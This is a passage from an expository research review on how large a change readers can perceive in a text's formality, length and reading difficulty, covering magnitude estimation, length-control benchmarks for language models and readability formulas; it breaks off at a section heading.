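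Power functions have fitted individual people's judgments of loudness and brightness well in some experiments but not in others. A product team can use the average curve to choose default settings for everyone, but it needs a person's own judgments to choose a personal setting or make a claim about what that person felt.

The flexibility objection matters less here because, for steering, the fact that the relationship is curved matters more than which formula describes it. Keller compared the power law only with a straight line, so another curve might have fit just as well.

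### Do people judge ratios at all?

In magnitude estimation, people judge ratios, so the method depends on their being able to tell when one thing is twice another. In 1996, the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out what must hold if the numbers they give are to be taken literally. Doubling a tone's loudness and then tripling it should lead to the same tone as tripling first and then doubling. Both should also match the tone people produce when asked directly for one "six times as loud" as the original.

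Ten listeners at the University of Regensburg adjusted the volume of a tone until it sounded a given number of times as loud. In 17 of 19 tests, it made no reliable difference whether they doubled the loudness and then tripled it, or tripled it first. But in 16 of those 17, the tone they reached in two steps didn't match the one they set directly as "six times as loud". For seven listeners with consistent results, the two-step tone was about 5 decibels louder on average, louder even than the tone they set for "seven times as loud". Weskott and Fanselow, who use this experiment to argue against magnitude estimation, describe the difference as running the other way.

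Even the successful half of the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because listeners who added fixed amounts of loudness would also have passed. Adding 5 and then 10 gives the same total as adding 10 and then 5. Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, defends a similar theory, in which people compare two stimuli by subtraction whether the instructions ask for a ratio or a difference. If so, a person who says "twice as warm" may mean only "a good deal warmer".

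The mental multiplication and division that magnitude estimation requires may itself distort people's judgements. In *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*, Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021) asked people to judge the brightness of a grey disc inside a larger grey square, which also affects how bright the disc looks. One group used a graphic rating scale, one judged ratios directly, and one used magnitude estimation. The curves for different surrounding squares were roughly parallel for the first two groups but diverged for the third, as if the square affected some discs more than others. A similar distortion in a steering study could make a warmth instruction appear to work better on some texts than on others when readers felt no such difference.

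Length may be an exception. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes* (2019) found that a ratio model accurately described people's judgments of length but failed for heaviness and brightness. By analogy, readers might judge "half as long" quite well and "half as warm" poorly, but this is a guess because the stimuli were not texts.

Magnitude estimation has worked poorly for sentences. *A Program for Experimental Syntax* (Sprouse, 2007) compared estimates of similar sentences against two different reference sentences. When people estimate the lengths of lines, replacing a 10-centimetre reference with a 20-centimetre one should halve every answer. With sentences, the first set of results did not predict the second. Sprouse concluded that the method gives something closer to an ordinary rating than to a measurement with equal units.

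The abstract of his later talk, *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, attributes this to the lack of a zero point. A light can be off, but it is hard to say what a sentence with no acceptability would be, so each participant has to invent a zero. The abstract, which draws on about 20 experiments, also reports that people tended to place ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was worse, as though they were sorting sentences into good and bad before choosing a number.

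Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, describe a direct test in which Sprouse adapted Narens's approach to sentences and found that participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability. They add that people given the entire number line use a small set of round numbers, often multiples of five or ten. These people may be treating the task as a rating scale with no upper limit.

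### Would an ordinary rating do as well?

Weskott and Fanselow tested this with German word order. They called a method more informative if word order explained a larger share of the variation in people's answers. In their first two experiments, two groups of 48 students judged the same sentences twice, two weeks apart, once as acceptable or unacceptable and once on a seven-point scale or by magnitude estimation. Word order explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the first experiment, whichever method the students used. In the second it explained 91% to 96%, except in one set of yes-or-no judgments, where it explained 83%. These shares are so high because the analysis averaged the judgments of each sentence across participants.

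In a third experiment, 24 students judged three word orders using both the seven-point scale and magnitude estimation. When the results were averaged by sentence, the two methods tied again, with word order explaining 88% of the variation in each. When the analysis kept the students separate, word order explained 79.3% of the variation in the seven-point ratings but only 54.4% in the magnitude estimates. Weskott and Fanselow suspect that when people can choose any number, their personal habits with numbers affect the data. The size of the gap is uncertain because it came mostly from one pair of word orders and the group was small, but the result doesn't support the claim that magnitude estimation captures more.

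Magnitude estimation's fine grain, the main argument for using it, matters less once researchers average ratings. The average of four ratings on a seven-point scale can already take about two dozen values. Weskott and Fanselow compared magnitude estimates from Keller's earlier work with five-point ratings that another group had collected for the same German word orders, and the two patterns matched closely.

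The methods also roughly agree on spacing. In the third experiment, the average rating fell from 6.38 for the normal order to 4.06 with the indirect object first and 3.15 with the direct object first. Putting the indirect object first therefore falls 72% of the way from the highest rating to the lowest, and 80% of the way on the log scale of the magnitude estimates. A designer could see from either method that these three sentences are not evenly spaced.

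### Numbers for chatbot replies

Research on chatbots has produced a more favourable, though qualified, result. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had people judge the readability and coherence of three chatbots' replies to 50 Reddit conversations. Forty people used a six-point scale, and another forty gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply fixed at 100.

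Raters who used magnitude estimation were more consistent with one another than those who used the six-point scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they reached 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for the other group. The 0.95 was the only score for this comparison that missed the study's significance level of 0.001. The raters using magnitude estimation took about 43 minutes on average, ten more than the other group.

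Raters' scores for readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 under magnitude estimation, but only at 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that the fixed value of 100 acted as an anchor, pulling both scores towards it. Alternatively, the raters may have formed one overall impression of how a reply compared with the human one and reported it twice. Either would make the raters look consistent without making them better judges of readability.

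Suppose readers in a study of side effects compare a rewrite with the original, which is fixed at 100 for both warmth and formality. If a change in warmth also shifts their formality ratings, the study has a serious fault, because the experimenter will record a side effect that the text doesn't have. Asking about warmth and formality in separate sessions, or asking separate groups, would reduce this risk.

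### Spacing a slider by judged steps

Much of Stevens's programme looks doubtful for text, because readers probably can't say reliably when one email is twice as warm as another, and an exponent measured for one attribute can't be used for another. But ordinary ratings and magnitude estimates both show that equal steps on a count or a score don't always feel equal, and researchers can use that finding without asking readers to judge ratios.

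Suppose a formality slider has five positions and runs from 40.4 to 69.1 on the Heylighen-Dewaele score, the two ends of Chang and colleagues' scale. Suppose again that felt formality grows with the square root of the score's distance above 40.4. Felt formality is scaled from 0 to 1 below.

| Position | Score, equal measured steps | Felt formality | Score, equal felt steps | Felt formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
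| 1 | 40.4 | 0 | 40.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 0.50 | 42.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 54.8 | 0.71 | 47.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 61.9 | 0.87 | 56.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 69.1 | 1 | 69.1 | 1 |

If every click changes the measured score by the same amount, the first click accounts for half of the total felt change and the last for only 13%. For the clicks to feel equal, the score has to change by small amounts at the bottom of the scale and by larger amounts toward the top.

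The same curve affects how large a steering error feels. Landing at 0.2 instead of 0.1 is as large an error on Chang and colleagues' scale as landing at 0.9 instead of 0.8, but on this curve the first would feel about 2.4 times as large as the second.

A real slider shouldn't rely on an assumed exponent. Designers could write versions of several texts at perhaps a dozen known scores, have readers rate them or compare them in pairs, and draw a smooth curve through the judged positions. They would then use the curve to find the scores whose judged positions are equally spaced, and make those the slider's settings. Readers may not treat the points on a rating scale as evenly spaced, so a second group should check the result. These readers would see three neighbouring versions and say whether the middle one seems closer to the lower or the upper. If the middle version is well placed, they should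 split about evenly.

Measuring the curve can also reveal shapes that a power law can't produce. Some users of Panigrahi and August's slider could barely tell neighbouring positions apart at either end. A power curve can bunch the levels together at one end but not at both. If the levels do bunch at both ends, the settings there need to be further apart than in the middle. If neighbouring settings are still within one JND of each other after that, the slider has too many positions.

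## How far off can a text's length be before readers notice?

Length is the easiest attribute to set a tolerance band for because anyone can count the words in a text. But no published study seems to have measured the just-noticeable difference (JND) for the length of a whole text. The closest study is an experiment on single sentences.

### Judging a sentence at a glance

Matthews and Folivi (2023), in *Omit needless words*, showed 88 adults pages from published scientific articles for two seconds each. One sentence on each page, between 10 and 24 words long, was in bold, and participants pressed a key to say whether it had more or fewer than 17 words. They knew beforehand that a 17-word sentence fills about a line and a half, and they saw after every answer whether they were right.

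Participants were right about 90% of the time. The just-noticeable difference was between 1.53 and 1.60 words in all four groups, a Weber fraction of about 9%. They were evidently judging by the number of lines rather than counting words. Accuracy hardly fell when the page was upside down or mirror-reversed, and in every condition participants got one 16-word sentence wrong more than two times in three. That sentence began near the end of a line, filled the next and finished at the start of a third.

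The 9% JND is probably too small for a steering benchmark. Participants had practised, and only those who passed the practice round went on to the main trials. They also compared each sentence with a standard they had learned rather than with a second sentence. If their memory of the standard added no noise, comparing two sentences would raise the JND by a factor of √2, to about 2.2 words or 13%. Because 17 words was the only standard, we can't tell from this experiment whether the same percentage holds at 170 or 1,700 words.

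### Dots, seconds and lines

A reader could compare the lengths of longer texts by word count, reading time or the space each text fills. Psychologists have measured how well people notice differences in number, duration and size, but not with texts.

To test how well people perceive number, researchers usually show them two groups of dots, too briefly to count, and ask which has more. Telling 13 dots from 10 is about as hard as telling 130 from 100. In this field, the Weber fraction usually means the noise in one impression divided by the number of dots, and it is close to the 75% JND. It averaged 16% in *Individual differences in non-symbolic numerical abilities predict mathematical achievements but contradict ATOM*, with wide variation between people. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, reviewed more than 68 experiments and found averages for young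 adults from under 10% to over 60%. Dots are also only a rough substitute for words, since nobody sees a 1,000-word article as 1,000 separate objects.

Results for duration are more consistent. In *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus*, 20 people judged the lengths of vibrations on the skin. The threshold rose from 73 milliseconds for a 0.5-second vibration to 194 milliseconds for a 1.5-second one, and averaged 13% of the duration. *Perceived Duration* found 8% to 12% for stimuli of half a second and one second. Reading takes minutes, but the threshold may stay proportional to duration over that range. When people estimated intervals of 2 to 32 minutes in *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, the spread of their estimates grew in proportion to the interval. At 240 words a minute, those intervals correspond to texts of about 480 to 7,700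 words. Reading time is an imperfect proxy for length, though, because an easy text takes less time to read than a hard one of the same length, and a dull one may seem longer.

People judge visual extent most finely. Weber's best observers could detect a 1% difference between lines, and participants in *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* had lower Weber fractions for size than for number. In a typical line test, such as the one in *Dissociations and interactions between time, numerosity and space processing*, people see two lines, one after the other, for 600 milliseconds each and judge which was longer. Unlike a line's extent, a text's extent also depends on the font, the column width and the number of headings, and a long answer runs off the screen.

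The sentence experiment suggests that readers use a text's visible extent to judge its length when they can see it. If so, they might notice a difference of a few per cent between two short answers in the same layout, but with two long articles they would have to rely on scrolling and memory. The Weber fraction for text could then jump once a text no longer fits on one screen. Until someone tests this, 15% is only a convenient assumption for working through an example.

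### A band that grows with the target

If the Weber fraction is a constant w, one JND at a target of L words is w × L words:

tolerance band = L × (1 − w) to L × (1 + w)

At 15%, a 100-word target tolerates 15 words either way and a 1,000-word target tolerates 150. The band grows in words but stays the same size in log word count, because

log(1.15 × L) − log(L) = log(1.15)

whatever L is. (For the lower edge to be exactly as far from the target on a log scale, it should be L ÷ 1.15. That makes it 87 words instead of 85 for a 100-word target.)

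Chang and colleagues' length axis is linear in words, so a band of 0.05 either way on it is 72 words everywhere.

| Target (words) | 15% band | Linear band | Linear band as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85–115 | 28–172 | ±72% |
| 300 | 255–345 | 228–372 | ±24% |
| 1,000 | 850–1,150 | 928–1,072 | ±7% |
| 1,400 | 1,190–1,610 | 1,328–1,472 | ±5% |

The two bands have the same width only for a target of about 480 words. For a 100-word target, the linear band is so wide that a one-word reply would pass, because the axis counts any text under 78 words as 78. For a 1,400-word target, the linear band is only about a third as wide as a 15% JND would justify.

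The repair is to use the logarithm of the word count for the axis:

position = log(words ÷ 78) ÷ log(1,509 ÷ 78)

A 15% increase in length now moves a text by 0.047 wherever it starts, so one tolerance works for the whole axis, which spans about 21 JNDs.

The change also affects side-effect scores. On the linear axis, cutting the earlier example's 600-word news article to 450 words counts the same as cutting a 1,400-word article to 1,250. With a 15% JND, readers comparing the two versions would pick the longer version about 92% of the time for the 600-word article, but about 71% of the time for the 1,400-word article, which is below the threshold.

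### How benchmarks score a wrong length

Benchmarks that test only length already work in percentages. The most widely reused is LIFEBench, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, built from 360 tasks in English and Chinese. Each task comes with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and the prompt asks for exactly, at most or at least that length. For exact targets the scoring is

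deviation = (output length − target) ÷ target

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the output is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long

Zhang and colleagues penalise outputs that are too long less than those that are too short, because a user can delete the excess. An output 10% too short therefore gets the same score, 61, as one 25% too long.

Later work mostly uses simpler formulas. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 minus the absolute deviation as a fraction of the requested length, falling to zero for a miss of 100% or more. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to the average length of five outputs. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, reports the share of stories within 10% of the requested length. The table compares these rules for a 1,000-word target.

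| Output (words) | LIFEBench score | 1 minus deviation, × 100 | Within 10% | Within a 15% JND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 78 | 95 | yes | yes |
| 1,050 | 90 | 95 | yes | yes |
| 870 | 52 | 87 | no | yes |
| 1,130 | 77 | 87 | no | yes |
| 500 | 8 | 50 | no | no |
| 2,000 | 14 | 0 | no | no |

The LIFEBench score has no tolerance band and falls fastest close to the target, where readers are least likely to notice an error. The curve is deliberately steep there to separate models whose errors are small. A score meant to reflect what readers perceive would stay flat within a tolerance band and fall only outside it. LIFEBench does treat halving and doubling a text's length as almost equally bad, as a log scale would, whereas the linear formula gives half marks for halving and none for doubling.

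Averaging several outputs before scoring can hide large errors. A model that alternated between 500 and 1,500 words would get full marks for a 1,000-word target, even though every output missed it by 500 words. He and colleagues therefore also report the variation between runs. But outputs can be consistent and still far from the target. On a task with 100 sections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs varied by only 2% but averaged 176 words, less than 1% of the target.

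### How close models get

In LIFEBench's results from early 2025, only three of 26 models scored 60 or more on exact length targets, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed by 13% on average. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored over 40.

Models available in early 2026 were still inaccurate when writing to story-length targets. For *StoryScope*, five models each wrote more than 10,000 stories, with a median target of 5,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by 17% on average and landed within 10% of the target 38% of the time. The other four missed by 35% to 40% and were within 10% in fewer than a fifth of their stories. GPT-5.4's typical miss was 40%, although its stories were only 409 words too long on average because the long ones offset the short ones. A 40% miss is more than twice the hypothetical JND.

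One likely cause of length errors is that models lose track of how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small open models estimated the length of their own output, and their errors grew as the text got longer. LIFEBench asked models to add a word count to their answers, and the four it presents as typical undercounted short texts and overcounted long ones. To address this problem, *LARFT* trained models with both a length reward and practice at counting the words in their own outputs. Their scores on three length benchmarks rose by an average of 21 points.

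Prompting can produce a similar effect. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), the prompt had the model write countdown markers as it went, and about 99% of the outputs were exactly the right length. The passages were a few hundred tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

### When one word too many matters

Exact control matters most when a length limit doesn't depend on what readers perceive. A form with a 280-character maximum will reject 281 characters, although no reader could notice the difference. The tolerance for such a limit is zero above the maximum and as much as the user will accept below it.

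In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked 20 current models for military planning briefs, told them about a 3,000-word cap, and cut off everything past it before grading. Thirteen models exceeded the cap at least once, and 289 of the 660 briefs lost their endings. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time, averaging 5,239 words, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 27 of 30 briefs. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 3,034 words, an excess of about 1% that a reader would not notice, but 17 of its 30 briefs were over the cap and were cut off.

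A model whose average length is below the cap can still exceed it often. Kimi K3 averaged 2,819 words but exceeded the 3,000-word cap in a third of its briefs. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded it, but its briefs averaged 2,333 words, about 670 below the cap, and even the longest was about 500 words short. The more a model's lengths vary, the further below the cap it has to aim. If the standard deviation is 5% of the average, the model must aim for about 2,690 words to exceed the cap only once in a hundred attempts.

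Speaking time can be an approximate target or a strict limit. A wedding guest who asks for a two-minute toast won't mind an extra ten seconds, but a radio station with a 30-second slot will. Because the station's limit is in seconds, the right word count depends on how fast the speaker talks. The slot holds 75 words at 150 words a minute and 90 words at 180.

Spoken answers may need a different target length as well as a different tolerance. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared the voice and text versions of several chatbots. Gemini's median answer was 404 words in text and 44 in voice. At 150 words a minute, these would take about 2 minutes 40 seconds and 18 seconds to say. Claude's median fell from 217 words in text to 76 in voice, while GPT's stayed almost the same (118 and 113).

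### When an answer is too long

A user who asks a question without mentioning length still has some length in mind. Human raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset for training models, scored verbosity from 1 to 5 relative to the length someone would expect from the prompt. A 300-word answer can therefore be verbose for one question and short for another.

There is little direct evidence on how people react when an answer runs longer than intended. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, found limited research on message length but warns that short messages can frustrate users and long ones can lose their attention. In a study of a voice assistant, *LLM-Mediated Domain-Specific Voice Agents* (2024), two participants were annoyed by one version's long-winded answers, and another found a different version too brief. Raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared pairs of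 written answers in several languages, slightly favoured the longer one. The preference grew with the gap in length, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words. All the answers were under 300 words, and the longer ones may have contained more information, so the result is weak evidence about padding.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate padding by using 304 prompts that need very little text, such as a request for a country's capital, each paired with the shortest sufficient answer. A model's score is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer. The median excess varied by about a factor of ten across 76 models. Character counts suit this task because percentages exaggerate small differences when the target is very short. Replying "It's Paris" instead of "Paris" doubles the length, and everyone can see the difference, but hardly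 anyone would complain. The benchmark doesn't measure how much excess users will tolerate, since no users rated the outputs.

Companies that sell access to models offer developers only coarse control over length. OpenAI's help page says the verbosity setting for its GPT-5 models, which can be low, medium or high, affects the amount of detail "but not hard limits". Developers can set a maximum number of tokens but not a minimum. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists five verbosity levels. If five levels were evenly spaced on a log scale from 78 to 1,509 words, each would be about twice as long as the one below, a difference of more than five JNDs of 15% each. Users could easily tell such levels apart, but someone who wants an answer 10% shorter would still have to ask for it in the prompt.

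## How large a change in reading difficulty can readers feel?

Reading difficulty is harder to measure than length. The usual measure, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, can fall by several grades while the text stays about as hard to read. No published experiment seems to have varied a text's grade in small steps and asked readers which version was harder. Nor does any seem to have done this with the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. Existing studies use two or three versions of each text, often far apart in difficulty, so they put only rough limits on the just-noticeable difference (JND).

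### Lowering the grade with a full stop

In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Fishburne, Kincaid and colleagues (1975) developed the grade formula for enlisted US Navy personnel. They set its weights using cloze tests, in which people fill in words missing from a passage. The grade therefore estimates how well people will understand a text and was not fitted to how hard the text feels.

Take the sentence "The committee postponed its decision because two members were ill; the chairman will announce a new date on Friday." It has 19 words and 29 syllables, so

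grade = 0.39 × 19 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 19) − 15.59 = 9.8

Changing the semicolon to a full stop makes two sentences with an average of 9.5 words:

grade = 0.39 × 9.5 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 19) − 15.59 = 6.1

Splitting sentences can lower a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade by 3.7 without removing any words. In a 600-word article with 30 sentences, splitting four or five of them lowers the grade by about one. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showed how easy this is to exploit by greatly improving the grades of simplification systems' output with only a minor effect on two other automatic scores. They suggest looking at the formula's components separately instead.

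Splitting a long sentence might still help the reader. Nomoto (2023) tested this in *The Fewer Splits are Better* with 221 complex sentences, each rewritten once as two sentences and once as three. Seven native speakers with degrees judged each set. They found the two-sentence version easier than the original in 65% to 67% of judgments, and the three-sentence version easier in 61% to 62%. When they compared the two rewrites directly, they preferred two sentences in 58% of judgments and three in 40%, and were unsure in the rest.

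The formula would usually give a lower grade to a sentence split into three than to one split into two. One of Nomoto's examples is a 24-word sentence about a footballer. Splitting it in two cuts the average sentence length to 11 words, and splitting it in three cuts it to 8. Those cuts alone lower the grade by 5.1 and 6.2. But the three-sentence version repeats the player's full name in every sentence, and the judges generally rated three-sentence versions as less fluent.

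If that example is typical, splitting can lower the grade by five or six without producing a difference of one JND, since neither rewrite reached 75%. But a preference is not quite the same as a correct answer. Some splits may have made the text worse, which would lower the percentage even if people could easily tell the versions apart.

Readers can find a text harder even when its sentences are shorter. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write stories while a second model predicted how long people would look at each word. They used these predictions to steer the Llama model towards words that people read slowly or quickly. Steering towards slow reading produced longer and rarer words, and 24 readers rated those stories harder, although the sentences tended to get shorter. For native speakers,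 the length and familiarity of the words accounted for the whole difference in reading time.

So a model can hit the requested grade with text that feels no easier, or miss it with text that does.

### How well do grades match people's judgments?

The largest collection of human judgments on this question is the CLEAR corpus, which has 4,724 English excerpts from sources such as Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia. About 1,100 people, recruited as teachers, made some 111,000 comparisons between pairs of excerpts, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a score for each excerpt. On average, an excerpt appeared in about 47 comparisons.

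Even so, the scores are noisy. Trott and Rivière (2024), in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, report a correlation of only 0.63 between two random splits of the human data. A standard correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the full set from the agreement between its halves:

2 × 0.63 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 0.77

By this estimate, nearly a quarter of the variation in the full scores is noise. If an excerpt's difficulty is still that uncertain after dozens of comparisons, a single reader's impression must be much less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the full scores at 0.76, which is one reason researchers consider using models as judges.

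In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) checked common formulas against 1,000 of these excerpts and four other datasets. On CLEAR, the Flesch grade had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, ignoring the sign. This means that the formula and the human scores put a random pair of excerpts in the same order of difficulty about 68% of the time. Counting difficult words did slightly better, at 70%.

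The match also depends on the kind of text. The correlation was 0.58 for a small set of human-selected answers to "why" questions, but only 0.15, which was not significant, for summaries of scientific papers. So a tolerance band set in grade levels might work passably for one benchmark and hardly at all for another.

Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons raters gave for their judgments of 90 explanations written by GPT-4, and wording came up most often. Raters also called a text "elementary" because it used examples or analogies, and "high school" or "graduate" because of when students normally meet the topic. Of all these features, the grade formula measures only word length. When a user asks for a rewrite, the topic stays the same, but the model may well add an analogy, which could make the text feel easier without changing its grade.

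### When a model makes a text easier or harder

Trott and Rivière also ran one of the first tests of whether people notice when a language model changes a text's difficulty. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each of 100 CLEAR excerpts twice, once to be easier and once to be harder, at about the same length. Fifty-nine people each rated about 50 texts from 1 (very challenging to understand) to 5 (very easy).

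| Version | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 4.48 | 0.80 |
| Original | 3.97 | 1.13 |
| Harder | 2.50 | 1.25 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but that only shows that the averages differ. To estimate how often a reader would notice, treat each row as a bell curve and ask how often a random rating from one beats a random rating from another:

easier beats original: Φ((4.48 − 3.97) ÷ √(0.80² + 1.13²)) = Φ(0.37) = 64%

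original beats harder: Φ((3.97 − 2.50) ÷ √(1.13² + 1.25²)) = Φ(0.87) = 81%

By the 75% standard, the easier rewrites were about half a JND from the originals and the harder ones about 1.3 JNDs.

These figures probably understate what a user would notice. No rater saw two versions of the same excerpt, so the standard deviations include differences between excerpts and between people. If those differences made up half of the variance, a reader comparing two versions of the same excerpt would be right 70% of the time for the easier rewrites and 89% for the harder ones. The easier rewrites would still fall short of one JND.

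The scale's maximum of 5 may also have hidden part of the improvement, since the original texts already averaged almost 4. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the easier texts would put about a quarter of the ratings above 5. This makes the 64% less trustworthy than the 81%.

Säuberli and colleagues also found it harder to speed up reading than to slow it down. They point out that reading effort has a minimum but no maximum. If the same asymmetry holds for what readers feel, they will notice a rewrite that is too hard more than one that is too easy by the same amount, so the tolerance band should be narrower above the target difficulty than below it.

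Trott and Rivière asked for "easier" and "harder" rewrites without setting target levels, so we can't tell from their results how many grades make up a JND. They also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so some may have been easier because they left out content.

### Reading time and comprehension

People can read a text faster, or understand it better, without feeling that it was easier. The best evidence on both comes from 30 *Guardian* articles that experienced language teachers had simplified for learners of English. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 180 adult native speakers as they read paragraphs from these articles, half original and half simplified. The readers answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph.

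| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 20.8 | 16.9 |
| Time spent on each word looked at | 311 ms | 299 ms |
| Words read per second | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Time to answer a question | 9.5 s | 9.5 s |

The shorter sentences alone lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 1.5, and the slightly shorter words should lower it a little more. This change is closer in size to a typical steering request than any change in the rewriting studies.

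Reading got about 4% faster. In the experiments on duration, people needed a difference of roughly 8% to 13% to notice, so these readers probably couldn't have told from the time alone that they were reading faster. They might have noticed that they finished sooner, since an average paragraph took about 26 seconds in the original and 20 in the simplified version. The simplified paragraph was 23 words shorter, which accounted for about five of the six seconds saved.

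Simplification significantly reduced reading time per word for only 42% of the readers and in only 44% of the paragraphs. It significantly increased reading time in 21% of the paragraphs, even though a professional had rewritten them to be easier.

Comprehension improved by 2.3 percentage points on average, but only four of the 180 readers improved significantly. That count is weak evidence of how many people benefited, because each reader answered only 27 questions per version. Someone who normally gets 80% right would need a gain of about 21 points to reach significance, and about four or five readers would reach it by chance alone. The average across all readers is better evidence, and it suggests that the paragraphs were slightly easier to understand.

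Reading time, comprehension and felt difficulty may therefore have different thresholds. With enough readers, an experiment can detect a change in reading time that no individual would notice. Comprehension changes even less, and a single question per paragraph measures it poorly. For a tolerance band based on what users perceive, neither measure can replace asking people which version seems harder. Reading time and comprehension matter more when a rewrite is meant to help someone read or understand a text, such as a medical leaflet, because a change too small to feel could still be useful.

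The grade also poorly predicts which rewrites people read faster. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, extended the eye-tracking data to 638 readers, including second-language speakers. For each text, they compared the change in reading behaviour with the change in its score under 20 methods, including classic formulas, commercial tools used in schools and prompted language models. The correlations were generally low and often not significant. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which a small language model can calculate and which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it.

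This comparison is useful because both versions of a text cover the same content. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues instead predicted reading times across different texts, most scoring methods looked better, especially the classic formulas. Part of their apparent success seems to come from detecting difficult topics, which doesn't help when rewriting a single text.

Eye-tracking results also need careful interpretation. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) describes a Danish experiment in which 12 people read passages by three famous authors and imitations written by Microsoft's Copilot. The readers' eyes paused for less time on the imitations, which suggests easier reading. But their pupils were slightly larger for the imitations of two of the authors, which suggests more effort or interest.

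*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot answers that made readers look back more often were more likely to have been preferred by other people. Looking back is normally a sign of difficulty, but a longer answer also gives readers more to look back at. An evaluator who counted every look back against an answer could therefore penalise the better one.

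### The same change for different readers

Second-language readers benefit more from simplification than native speakers do. In the larger eye-tracking dataset, simplifying the *Guardian* paragraphs reduced reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for second-language speakers. The gain was significant for 42% of native speakers and 69% of second-language speakers.

The JND may shrink by less than those savings suggest, because it depends on noise as well as on the size of the effect. If everyone in a group had gained equally, the two shares would mean that the effect, relative to the noise in reading times, was about 1.4 times as large for second-language readers. Their threshold for reading time would then be about 30% lower. This is a rough calculation, and the threshold for felt difficulty could differ by more or less.

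Säuberli and colleagues' study hints that it could differ by more. Half of their 24 readers were second-language speakers, all at one of the two highest CEFR levels. The harder stories raised difficulty ratings in both groups, but much more sharply among the second-language readers, perhaps because they met more words they didn't know. Beginners might react even more strongly.

Native readers also differed in how much simplification helped them. Among the 180 tested, slower readers gained more speed from the simplified paragraphs (a correlation of 0.37). Readers who scored badly on the original paragraphs also appeared to gain the most in comprehension (a correlation of 0.66), but someone unlucky on the original questions will tend to do better on the next set anyway. If all the readers were equally able and their scores varied only by luck, the correlation would be about 0.71, so this result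 is weak evidence that poor comprehenders benefit more.

A reader's background, as well as their skill, affects how difficult they find a text. *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions* (2021) found that people scroll differently through texts of different reading levels, and that what makes a text difficult depends partly on who is reading. A nurse and an accountant may disagree about which version of a hospital letter is easier, even if both read fluently.

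Experts may notice changes that learners miss. In *Evaluating Readability of LLM-Simplified Texts Using Human Judgments and Automated Metrics*, Ichidate, Dai and Ogata used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simplify eight passages for Japanese engineering students. Average sentence length fell from 25 words to 13, and the Flesch reading ease score, which is calculated from the same two measures as the grade, rose by 16.8 points. Together these changes imply a drop of about five grades. Two native-speaking experts generally rated the simplified passages as more suitable for learners. Sixteen students rated the reading materials on six features, and those who had read the originals did not differ significantly on any of them from those who had read the simplified versions. Both groups rated sentence complexity 3.25 out of 5 on average.

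This result doesn't rule out that learners can feel a five-grade change. The experts rated both versions of every passage and could compare them, while each student read only one. With eight students in each group, a difference would have to be about one and a half standard deviations to show up reliably. Finally, the students rated suitability, and a text can be easier without suiting them better.

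The students' ratings differed most for figurative expressions, by about 1.0 standard deviations, and rare words, by 0.86. The experts' ratings of vocabulary also correlated with the share of uncommon words, but their ratings of sentence length did not correlate significantly with actual sentence length. As in the gaze-guided stories, readers seem to respond more to vocabulary than to sentence length.

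### Should the band be a fixed number of grades?

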